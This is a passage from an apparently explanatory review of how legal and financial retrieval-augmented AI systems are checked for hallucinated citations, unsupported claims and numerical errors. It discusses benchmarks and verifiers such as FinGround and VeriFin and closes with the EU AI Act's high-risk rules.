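| Case doesn't exist | Used a made-up reporter and random numbers | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Wrong page | Changed the pincite to an earlier page of the same judgment | 52.8 | Very low | 18.9 | 50.9 |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
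| Misstated holding | Changed the legal point, or used a model's false statement of it | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 48.9 |

Claude Code's overall recall and its results on the other four types imply that it found almost none of the wrong pages. This accounts for much of the gap between it and GPT-5.

The perfect scores on non-existent cases probably overstate how reliable the checks are. The made-up reporters, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", are easy to spot for anyone who knows the real series. An invented citation in a real filing is harder to catch if it uses a genuine reporter and plausible numbers.

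Altered quotations need a stricter check than word overlap. CiteGuard-RAG accepts a sentence if a tenth of its words appear in the source, so it would pass them all. An exact text match would catch most alterations, as long as it allowed for brackets and omissions.

Wrong page citations were hard to find partly because the agents often had no page numbers to check against. Of the judgments they retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only Westlaw and LexisNexis provide page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 confirmed two quotations from a Supreme Court case but left the page as pending because the free copy had no page markers. This was the right response, since a better model would also have had no page numbers to check against.

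The benchmark also doesn't test whether a case is still good law, and CourtListener doesn't provide that information. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision. A system could therefore find all five types of error and still approve a citation to an overruled case.

### Running out of steps

GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average but reached the limit of 30 in 29.5% of the excerpts. Reaching the limit caused 36.7% of its missed errors. A higher limit would help, but the agent also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of the excerpts, usually after finding nothing the first time. Another 30.6% of the missed errors came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or replying in the wrong format.

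Real briefs would give the agent much more work. The excerpts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 across 193 pages. A builder should give each citation its own budget, block repeated lookups and list every citation the agent didn't finish checking.

Models newer than GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 are now available and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5 was already useful on the original briefs, where it found more than ten genuine slips by the lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe".

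### When the database doesn't contain the source

The test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.6%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed lookup as proof that the case was invented.

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations from other sources and left 33 undecided. One unpublished case couldn't be found on CourtListener by its Westlaw number, but GPT-5 found a document from another federal case that cited the same number. Claude Code often searched for the text of the judgment instead. That search can confirm that the case exists, but not that the Westlaw number is right.

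Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much the choice of database can change a reported error rate. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software looked up each statute article they cited in a database of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of this database. With the smaller version, which had about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be false. With the larger one, which had 331 million, 0.1% to 1.1% did.

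The order of the four models also changed, but with 100 questions, chance could explain the difference between any two models in either version Ovcharov used.

A simple model explains most of the change. If courts have cited an article *k* times and the database holds a random share *p* of all citation records, the chance that the article appears in it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The smaller version held roughly 0.15% of the records. An article that courts had cited 100 times therefore had about a 14% chance of appearing in it, compared with 78% for one cited 1,000 times. A model that cited articles courts use less often would look less truthful even if every citation was correct.

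Ovcharov then looked up flagged citations in a separate register of legislation. The check against the smaller database had flagged 54 different citations from a fifth system, which Ovcharov's own company runs. All 54 were real, including six consecutive articles on customs offences. The check against the larger database flagged only four citations across all the systems. Two were clearly invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which may be an article the legislature has repealed.

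An earlier version of Ovcharov's paper reported the high rates as hallucinations and treated the 54 false alarms as a sign of caution. The corrected version recommends publishing the size and date of the database with every score. An evaluator should likewise report "not found in this database" instead of "does not exist". Even with a complete database, a lookup would miss the errors that Ovcharov considers more important, such as a real article cited for the wrong point or after it stopped applying.

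### Legal questions and false premises

Checking citations covers only part of a legal answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined every claim in the answers of eight systems, which paired two search methods, BM25 (keywords) and E5 (embeddings), with four generators. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The study counted a claim as an error if the evidence contradicted it or didn't settle it.

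The table gives the claim-level and answer-level error rates in per cent.

| System | GDPR claims | GDPR answers | Civil-law claims | Civil-law answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 41.1 |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 45.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 |
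| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest claim-level error rate on the GDPR, 1.5%, but its answers averaged 17.9 claims, so one in five still contained an error. Half of the 30 faulty answers had only one bad claim, so a check that removed or corrected individual claims could have repaired many of them.

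The paper's "strict" rates, which are supposed to count only contradictions, are harder to interpret. For BM25 with GPT-5 on civil law, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. Contradictions are a subset of all errors, so the strict rate can't be higher if both rates use the same labels. Das and colleagues also leave expert legal review of the error labels to future work.

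Some questions contain a false premise. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Many systems accepted the premise and explained a procedure that does not exist.

BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the benchmark's false-premise questions, but there were only 13 of them, so its true error rate could still have been about 20%. A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, including many more with false premises. The same system made errors on 30.8% of those about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about civil law.

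The false premise probably caused the system's errors on the GDPR questions, since its error rate on general GDPR research questions was only 15.6%. Its error rate on general civil law questions was 30.8%, so the expert's civil law questions seem to have been harder overall. E5 with GPT-4 did much better on the false-premise questions, with error rates of 11.5% and 6.5%.

An evaluator can guard against this by checking the question as well as the answer. For the registry question, it would extract the claim "the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry" and look for a passage that supports it. If it finds none, the system shouldn't explain the procedure, but it also shouldn't deny that the requirement exists until it has searched the whole law.

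### Due diligence

In compliance work, the evidence is often a company's own files. Before making a large investment, a fund reviews the target company's finances, contracts and operations. This review, called due diligence, can involve more than 100,000 documents. In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) tested Alban, an assistant based on GPT-4 that more than 50 people at an investment fund were using.

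Alban was given 300 documents from an IT consultancy and asked 121 questions in French, 20 times each. Human annotators then checked a sample of the answers and individual sentences. Depending on the subject, 12% to 20% of the sentences contained something that the cited sources didn't support, and nearly every answer had at least one such sentence. In one case, Alban reported a staff utilisation rate for 2019 that the source gave for 2017. The source identifiers were correct 99% of the time, so checking only the identifiers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

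GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, was a poor substitute for the annotators. It agreed with them 50% to 69% of the time on whether an answer stayed on topic, when chance would have produced 43% to 62%. For questions about IT, the annotators rated 32% of the answers fully relevant, and GPT-4o rated about twice as many that way. Agreement on whether the sources supported a sentence was higher, at 79% to 88%, but the agreement expected by chance was also higher, at 67% to 82%.

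Martinon and colleagues tried to correct the judge with a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge rates everything, people rate a random sample, and the difference on the sample corrects the overall score. In its simplest form, the estimate is

θ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ⱼ) − *y*ⱼ),

where *f* is the judge's rating, *y* is the human rating, *N* is the number of items that only the judge rated, and *n* is the size of the sample. If the judge accepts 85% of all sentences but is five points more generous than people on the sample, the estimate is 80%.

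The correction removes the judge's bias, but a judge that often disagrees with people adds little information. Nearly 4,000 judge ratings of whether sentences about finance were supported added only as much information as about 16 extra human ratings. For IT, they added less than a single human rating would. In a simulation, the judge had to agree with people 93% of the time to reduce the margin of error from 7 points to 4. Below that level of agreement, a compliance team may learn more from an extra afternoon of human labelling than from refining the judge's prompt.

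### Legal indicators

In *From Norms to Indicators (N2I-RAG)*, Al Mouatamid, Bonnin and Zahir (2026) had more success with a narrower task. Their system fills in a grid of 11 yes-or-no questions about a legal ban, such as whether it covers the whole country, whether it has exceptions and whether offenders face a fine. Researchers use such grids, called legal indicators, to compare countries.

Al Mouatamid and colleagues tested a system on bans on plastic bags and bottom trawling, mostly in French-speaking African countries. It searches for articles of law, grades their relevance and writes an answer. Two further agents check whether the cited text supports each statement and whether the answer fits the question. A final agent records 1 only if the answer is a complete yes, so partial or unclear answers count as 0.

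The table shows results with the model Mistral-Nemo, in per cent. Recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the system found, and specificity is the share of true "no" answers that it found.

| Version | Plastic bags: accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Trawling: accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.5 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 91.4 | 83.7 |
| Without the checking agents | 84.3 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
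| Search-only baseline | 77.7 | 86.4 | 67.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

The checking agents improved accuracy on both bans, by 13.2 and 9.0 points. They removed every false claim that a rule on plastic bags existed but hardly changed the number of such claims about trawling, where most of the gain came from finding rules that the system would otherwise have missed. The paper credits the checks with a much larger effect on false claims about trawling, but it compares the full system with the search-only baseline, which had a false-claim rate of 53.5%.

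Al Mouatamid and colleagues traced some of the remaining errors to missing documents. For Ivory Coast, the system recorded no penalties for breaking the plastic bag ban. This matched the source database but was legally wrong, because the penalties were in a separate decree that the database didn't include. In another case, the system had the text but took the phase-in period of the Democratic Republic of Congo's ban to mean that the ban was temporary.

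A "no" in such a grid should therefore come with a list of the documents searched. If a law refers to a later decree, the evaluator should check whether the collection contains it before recording that no penalty exists.

### Missing clauses

A claim-by-claim check can also pass a contract that omits a mandatory clause, such as the clause on third-party transfers in a data sharing agreement.

In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) try to prevent such omissions during the search. Their system writes data sharing agreements for health, education and finance one section at a time. For each section, it looks up the required elements in a formal outline of the document and in a graph of policy rules, then adds them to the search query. For the third-party section, where an ordinary search typically finds general passages about sharing data, CA-RAG adds terms such as "transfer mechanisms"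 and the duty to assess the impact on data protection.

When both methods retrieved six passages, CA-RAG raised precision from 52.7% to 56.9% and recall from 54.0% to 59.5%. People judged relevance only for passages that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. The recall calculation leaves out relevant evidence that both methods missed, so the recall figures are probably too high.

Kumar and colleagues also measured whether the passages covered the mandatory clauses:

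clause-evidence coverage = mandatory clauses with at least one supporting passage / all mandatory clauses.

In healthcare, CA-RAG covered more of the mandatory clauses than ordinary search did. In education, both methods already covered most of them. In finance, CA-RAG covered fewer than ordinary search, even though it found more relevant passages overall. Adding required terms to a query doesn't help if they don't match the wording of the available documents.

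Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the requirements only to the generator, without changing the search. This produced agreements with more of the mandatory clauses but lower scores for overall compliance and reliability. A model told that a clause is mandatory can write one without any evidence for its terms, and the clause would still pass a checklist that only tests whether it is present. GPT-4o-mini checked the finished agreements for missing clauses, which adds the usual uncertainty of an LLM judge.

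For a mandatory clause, the evaluator should check that the collection contains evidence for the clause's terms and that the finished clause matches that evidence. Someone who knows the law also has to keep the list of mandatory clauses up to date, because the evaluator can't detect that a clause is missing if it isn't on the list.

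## How reliable the checks are in finance

Company accounts are easier to check than most documents because software can recalculate many of the numbers. But a claim can share nearly every word with its passage and still be wrong, since a number's meaning depends on its row, column and the unit given above the table. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses Apple's income statement, in millions of dollars, as an example.

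| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 416,161 | 391,035 |
| Cost of goods sold | 220,960 | 210,352 |
| Research and development | 34,550 | 31,370 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 27,601 | 26,097 |
| Total operating expenses | Removed for the test | 57,467 |
| Nonoperating income (expense) | 321 | 269 |

The question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in 2025. The answer is $34,550 million + $27,601 million = $62,151 million. The invented drafts below each contain one typical error.

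| Error | Draft | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Operating expenses in 2025 were $57,467 million. | The number comes from the 2024 column. |
| Unit | Operating expenses in 2025 were $62,151 thousand. | The table is in millions. |
| Sign | Apple had a nonoperating expense of $321 million. | An expense would be in brackets, so this is income. |
| Metric | Operating expenses in 2025 were $283,111 million. | The sum includes the cost of goods sold, which Apple lists separately. |
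| Arithmetic | Operating expenses in 2025 were $61,151 million. | The draft uses the right numbers but adds them wrongly. |

A rule that only checks whether the draft's number appears in the passage would accept the draft with the wrong period, because 57,467 is in the table, and reject the correct answer, because 62,151 isn't.

### How FinGround checks a claim

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer about company filings into claims and sorts them into six types, each with its own check.

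| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Total revenue was $42.3 billion. | Compare the value, unit, period and company with a table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue declined in Q3 2024. | Compare the dates |
| Entity-attribute | The CFO is Jane Smith. | Find the name and compare the role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% year over year. | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | A reference to a securities rule | Look up the rule in a database |
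| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4%. | Work out the formula and recalculate |

For a computational claim, FinGround picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells, and accepts the claim if the result is within 0.5% of the claimed figure. For example, Apple's gross margin for 2025 is (416,161 − 220,960) / 416,161, or 46.9%.

This works only if the system can still tell which row and column a number came from. FinGround therefore keeps the headers with the cells when it cuts up a filing, and its search compares the question with both:

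sim(*q*, *t*) = 0.6 × cos(*q*, cell) + 0.4 × cos(*q*, header),

where *q* is the question, *t* is the table and cos is the similarity of their embeddings. When Guo and colleagues cut up filings without regard to table structure, 23% of the citations to table cells pointed to the wrong place.

A small model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. FinGround searches again for evidence on the unsupported claims where necessary and rewrites them with a citation to the paragraph or cell. If a company has restated a figure, FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict.

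FinGround can introduce new errors when it rewrites unsupported claims. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the source, but 4.1% contained a new mistake. One claim put the rise in an operating margin at 1.2 percentage points when it was 1.1. To avoid this risk, builders can set FinGround to delete unsupported claims instead.

### Giving every system the same evidence

A system with a better search will make fewer unsupported claims even if its evaluator does nothing useful. To separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the search, Guo and colleagues gave the competing systems FinGround's search results, a method they call retrieval-equalized evaluation. The table shows results in per cent on FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, was the strongest competitor.

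| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original retrieval | 18.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's retrieval | 11.3 | 75.8 |
| FinGround | 3.6 | 75.1 |

With the same retrieval, FinGround's rate of unsupported claims was 68% lower than GPT-4o's. Better retrieval accounts for about half of the total fall from 18.6% to 3.6%.

However, the checks did not produce more correct answers. FinGround answered 75.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. About a quarter of FinGround's answers were wrong, even though few of its claims lacked support. Some of the wrong answers may have reported a real figure for the wrong metric or year. A grounding check can pass such an answer because the figure does appear in the filing.

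Guo and colleagues also don't state who or what decided whether the claims in the finished answers had support, only that GPT-4o split every system's answers into claims. FinGround's own detector probably wasn't the judge, because the version that deletes flagged claims also scored 3.6%. If the detector had checked those answers and given the same results as before, it would have found almost nothing left to flag. If GPT-4o was the judge, it could have favoured FinGround, whose detector was trained on GPT-4o's labels. People would need to label a sample of the final answers to confirm the 68% reduction.

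### Near misses and the analysts' pilot

The detector is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 examples. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. Its F1 score for finding unsupported claims was 91.4%, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier method and 95.0% for GPT-4o. A query cost $0.003 with the detector and $0.047 with GPT-4o.

The paper first attributes the labels behind the 91.4% score to three finance experts, but later describes the score as a comparison with GPT-4o's labels. This inconsistency probably matters little, because the detector scored 90.8% against experts' labels on 200 of the answers.

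The detector did much worse on small errors. In a test of 50 claims whose numbers were within 5% of the true value, it caught 71.4% of the errors. With so few claims, the true rate could be from about 58% to 82%. Most of the errors it missed were percentages off by 0.3 points or less, or amounts of money off by up to 2%. For Apple's operating expenses, 2% is more than $1.2 billion.

Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of these near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 points. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number when a small error could have serious consequences.

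In a four-week pilot of the system at one financial firm, 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of them rated the system's practical acceptability at 4 or 5 out of 5. The analysts strongly preferred citations to a specific table cell, which let them check a number in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued explanations that put the draft's figure next to the conflicting figure in the source.

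The pilot's reported miss rate is 3.8%, based on 27 errors that FinGround missed and analysts noticed. But 27 out of 1,847 questions is 1.5%. A rate of 3.8% implies a total of about 710, and Guo and colleagues don't explain what that total counts. It may be the number of questions for which FinGround rewrote something. They report elsewhere that this happens for about 38% of questions, which would be about 700 here. If so, the 3.8% isn't the share of errors that FinGround missed.

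The count of 27 known misses leaves out errors that the analysts also missed. About 15 of the 27 were in calculated figures, where the search had failed to return the necessary inputs. Guo and colleagues consider wrong calculations the hardest errors for people to catch, so the real number of misses could be considerably higher. They describe the results as design signals from an uncontrolled pilot rather than precise estimates.

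### VeriFin's check on the Apple answer

VeriFin relies on XBRL, a format in which companies tag the numbers in their filings. A tag records what a number measures, its period and its unit, so software doesn't have to infer these from the layout of a table. For the question about Apple's operating expenses, the check has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the evidence and plans the check. It identifies the metric, the year, the unit and the line items needed.
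2. Software finds the tagged values for those items, 34,550 and 27,601. A value must match the required year and unit.
3. Software looks for a formula that doesn't depend on the draft answer. It may come from the question, from the filing's own record of which items add up to which subtotal, from a registry of standard financial metrics, or from a definition in the filing's text.
4. A program called Z3, which tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true, compares the result with the draft.

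For a subtotal, the formula has the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where each *x*ᵢ is a tagged value and *w*ᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the filing adds or subtracts it. If *v* is the draft's number, Z3 tests whether

|*f*(*x*) − *v*| ≤ τ.

The tolerance τ is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, which is $0.5 million for Apple. VeriFin returns "verified" if the condition holds and "violated" if it fails. It abstains if it can't establish a value or find a formula. It would verify a draft that gave 62,151 million and reject one that gave 57,467 million.

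Ordinary code could do this sum just as well. Z3 also identifies which conditions conflict, and VeriFin can send that information back to the generator so it can correct the answer.

VeriFin's tolerance is much stricter than FinGround's. If FinGround's 0.5% is relative to the result, it would accept any figure within about $311 million of Apple's total. A draft that gave $62,400 million would then pass FinGround's check and fail VeriFin's. VeriFin would also reject "$62.2 billion", which is correct to the nearest tenth of a billion. Setting the tolerance by the number of digits in the draft would allow rounded answers.

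### Zero false accepts

Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling, a set of 600 numerical questions about the filings of 28 US companies. They collected answers from several models and ran VeriFin and three other checkers on the same answers. FinDVer uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason over retrieved passages. VerifierFC generates ten lines of reasoning and picks one with a trained ranking model. The table shows the results for answers by Qwen3-30B, about 370 of which were correct. The numbers of correct answers accepted by FinDVer and VerifierFC are calculated from their published precision.

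| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 166 | 87 |
| FinDVer | 259 | 34 |
| VerifierFC | 77 | 27 |
| VeriFin | 304 | 0 |

VeriFin accepted more correct answers than any other checker and no wrong ones. It rejected 63 correct answers and abstained on two questions.

The LLM judge may have been a weak baseline. Hall and colleagues don't say which model did the judging, but each model may have judged its own answers, because the results varied so much depending on which model wrote them. The judge accepted 456 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only one by GPT-5.5.

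VeriFin had no false accepts with any of the six answer models on any of the three datasets. But how much this result means depends on how many wrong answers there were to catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 92 wrong answers on XBRLFiling, and VeriFin rejected them all. If its true false-accept rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 92 is (1 − *p*)⁹². This falls to 5% when

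*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 3.2%.

The result is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. For Qwen3-30B's 231 wrong answers, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.3%. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers, so its limit is 63%, and rejecting all three is very weak evidence. Many questions share a company or a formula, so the errors are less independent and the true limits are somewhat higher.

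When a generator makes few errors, most of the answers that a strict check rejects can be correct. VeriFin rejected GPT-5.5's three wrong answers along with 37 correct ones, so only 7.5% of the rejections were justified. Current leading models are stronger than GPT-5.5 and would probably make even fewer errors on these questions.

### Where VeriFin's results may not carry over

XBRLFiling suits VeriFin unusually well because Hall and colleagues created its questions from the same subtotal records that VeriFin can use to find a formula. A suitable formula therefore nearly always exists. With every answer model, VeriFin abstained on less than 3% of these questions.

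The other two datasets, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, contain questions about financial reports. They were harder, even though Hall and colleagues used only numerical questions suited to the method. They chose 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, and each TAT-DQA question also had to have a matching filing with XBRL tags. Depending on the answer model, VeriFin abstained on 18% to 51% of the FinanceBench questions and 20% to 38% of the TAT-DQA questions. Abstentions could be more common on unfamiliar questions, because 19 of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's registry are specific to FinanceBench.

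The LLM judge accepted almost all of GPT-5.5's answers to the TAT-DQA questions, including about 370 correct answers and 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted 282 correct answers and no wrong ones. It therefore withheld about 90 more correct answers than the judge did to stop 31 errors, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

VeriFin also depends on a language model to interpret the question. In one case, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026 and rejected it. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and wrongly adjusted it for depreciation. Z3 can't detect such mistakes, because it tests only the conditions it receives.

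The same weakness could lead to a false accept. If the generator and the planning model both misinterpret the question about Apple's expenses as referring to 2024, VeriFin would verify the wrong answer, because the tagged values for that year, 31,370 and 26,097, add up to 57,467. No such case appeared in the tests, but a builder can reduce the risk by using a separate rule to extract the year from the question.

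For documents without tags, such as a private company's files, a builder would need something closer to FinGround's matching of table cells. When documents have tags, VeriFin's approach is safer for numbers.

### Claims without a formula

Much of the information analysts want isn't numerical. Suppose a company warns in a filing that new tariffs could reduce profit margins, but a draft states that they will. Neither text contains figures to compare, so the evaluator needs an entailment model or an LLM judge to detect the change from "could" to "will".

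Hall and colleagues excluded questions that required only qualitative interpretation, so VeriFin's results don't apply to such claims. FinGround's test did include some, and cautious words such as "may", "could potentially" and "approximately" were involved in 52% of its false alarms. They also accounted for 5 of the 12 disagreements between the experts and GPT-4o over labels.

When a different model wrote the answers, the detector's F1 score also fell more on comparative claims (5.2 points) than on computational ones (1.8 points). Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to phrasing, which varies between models, whereas the arithmetic stays the same.

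These results are only indirect evidence about qualitative claims, because FinGround's six types don't separate them from the rest. The test of Alban, the due diligence assistant, was closer to an analyst's ordinary work, and up to a fifth of Alban's sentences contained something unsupported. A firm that uses VeriFin for its numbers therefore needs to separately test its check of the surrounding text, using examples in which a draft presents a risk as a forecast or drops a word such as "approximately".

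### What the EU AI Act requires

Guo and colleagues present FinGround partly as a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. They cite the Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy, and write that high-risk financial systems must comply by August 2026. That date is no longer correct, and the high-risk rules probably don't cover the analysis of company filings.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some financial ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

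The financial uses in Annex III concern individuals. They cover assessing a person's creditworthiness or credit score, and assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example close to FinGround's work. A system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets and financial statements is not high-risk, as long as its provider doesn't intend it to evaluate people's personal finances. By that reasoning, a system that answers analysts' questions about company filings isn't high-risk either. The final guidelines could differ.

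The same evaluator could fall under the rules for high-risk systems if a bank used it to check the income figures behind a person's mortgage score. This is because the European Commission proposes to treat connected AI components, explicitly including agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself change that classification.
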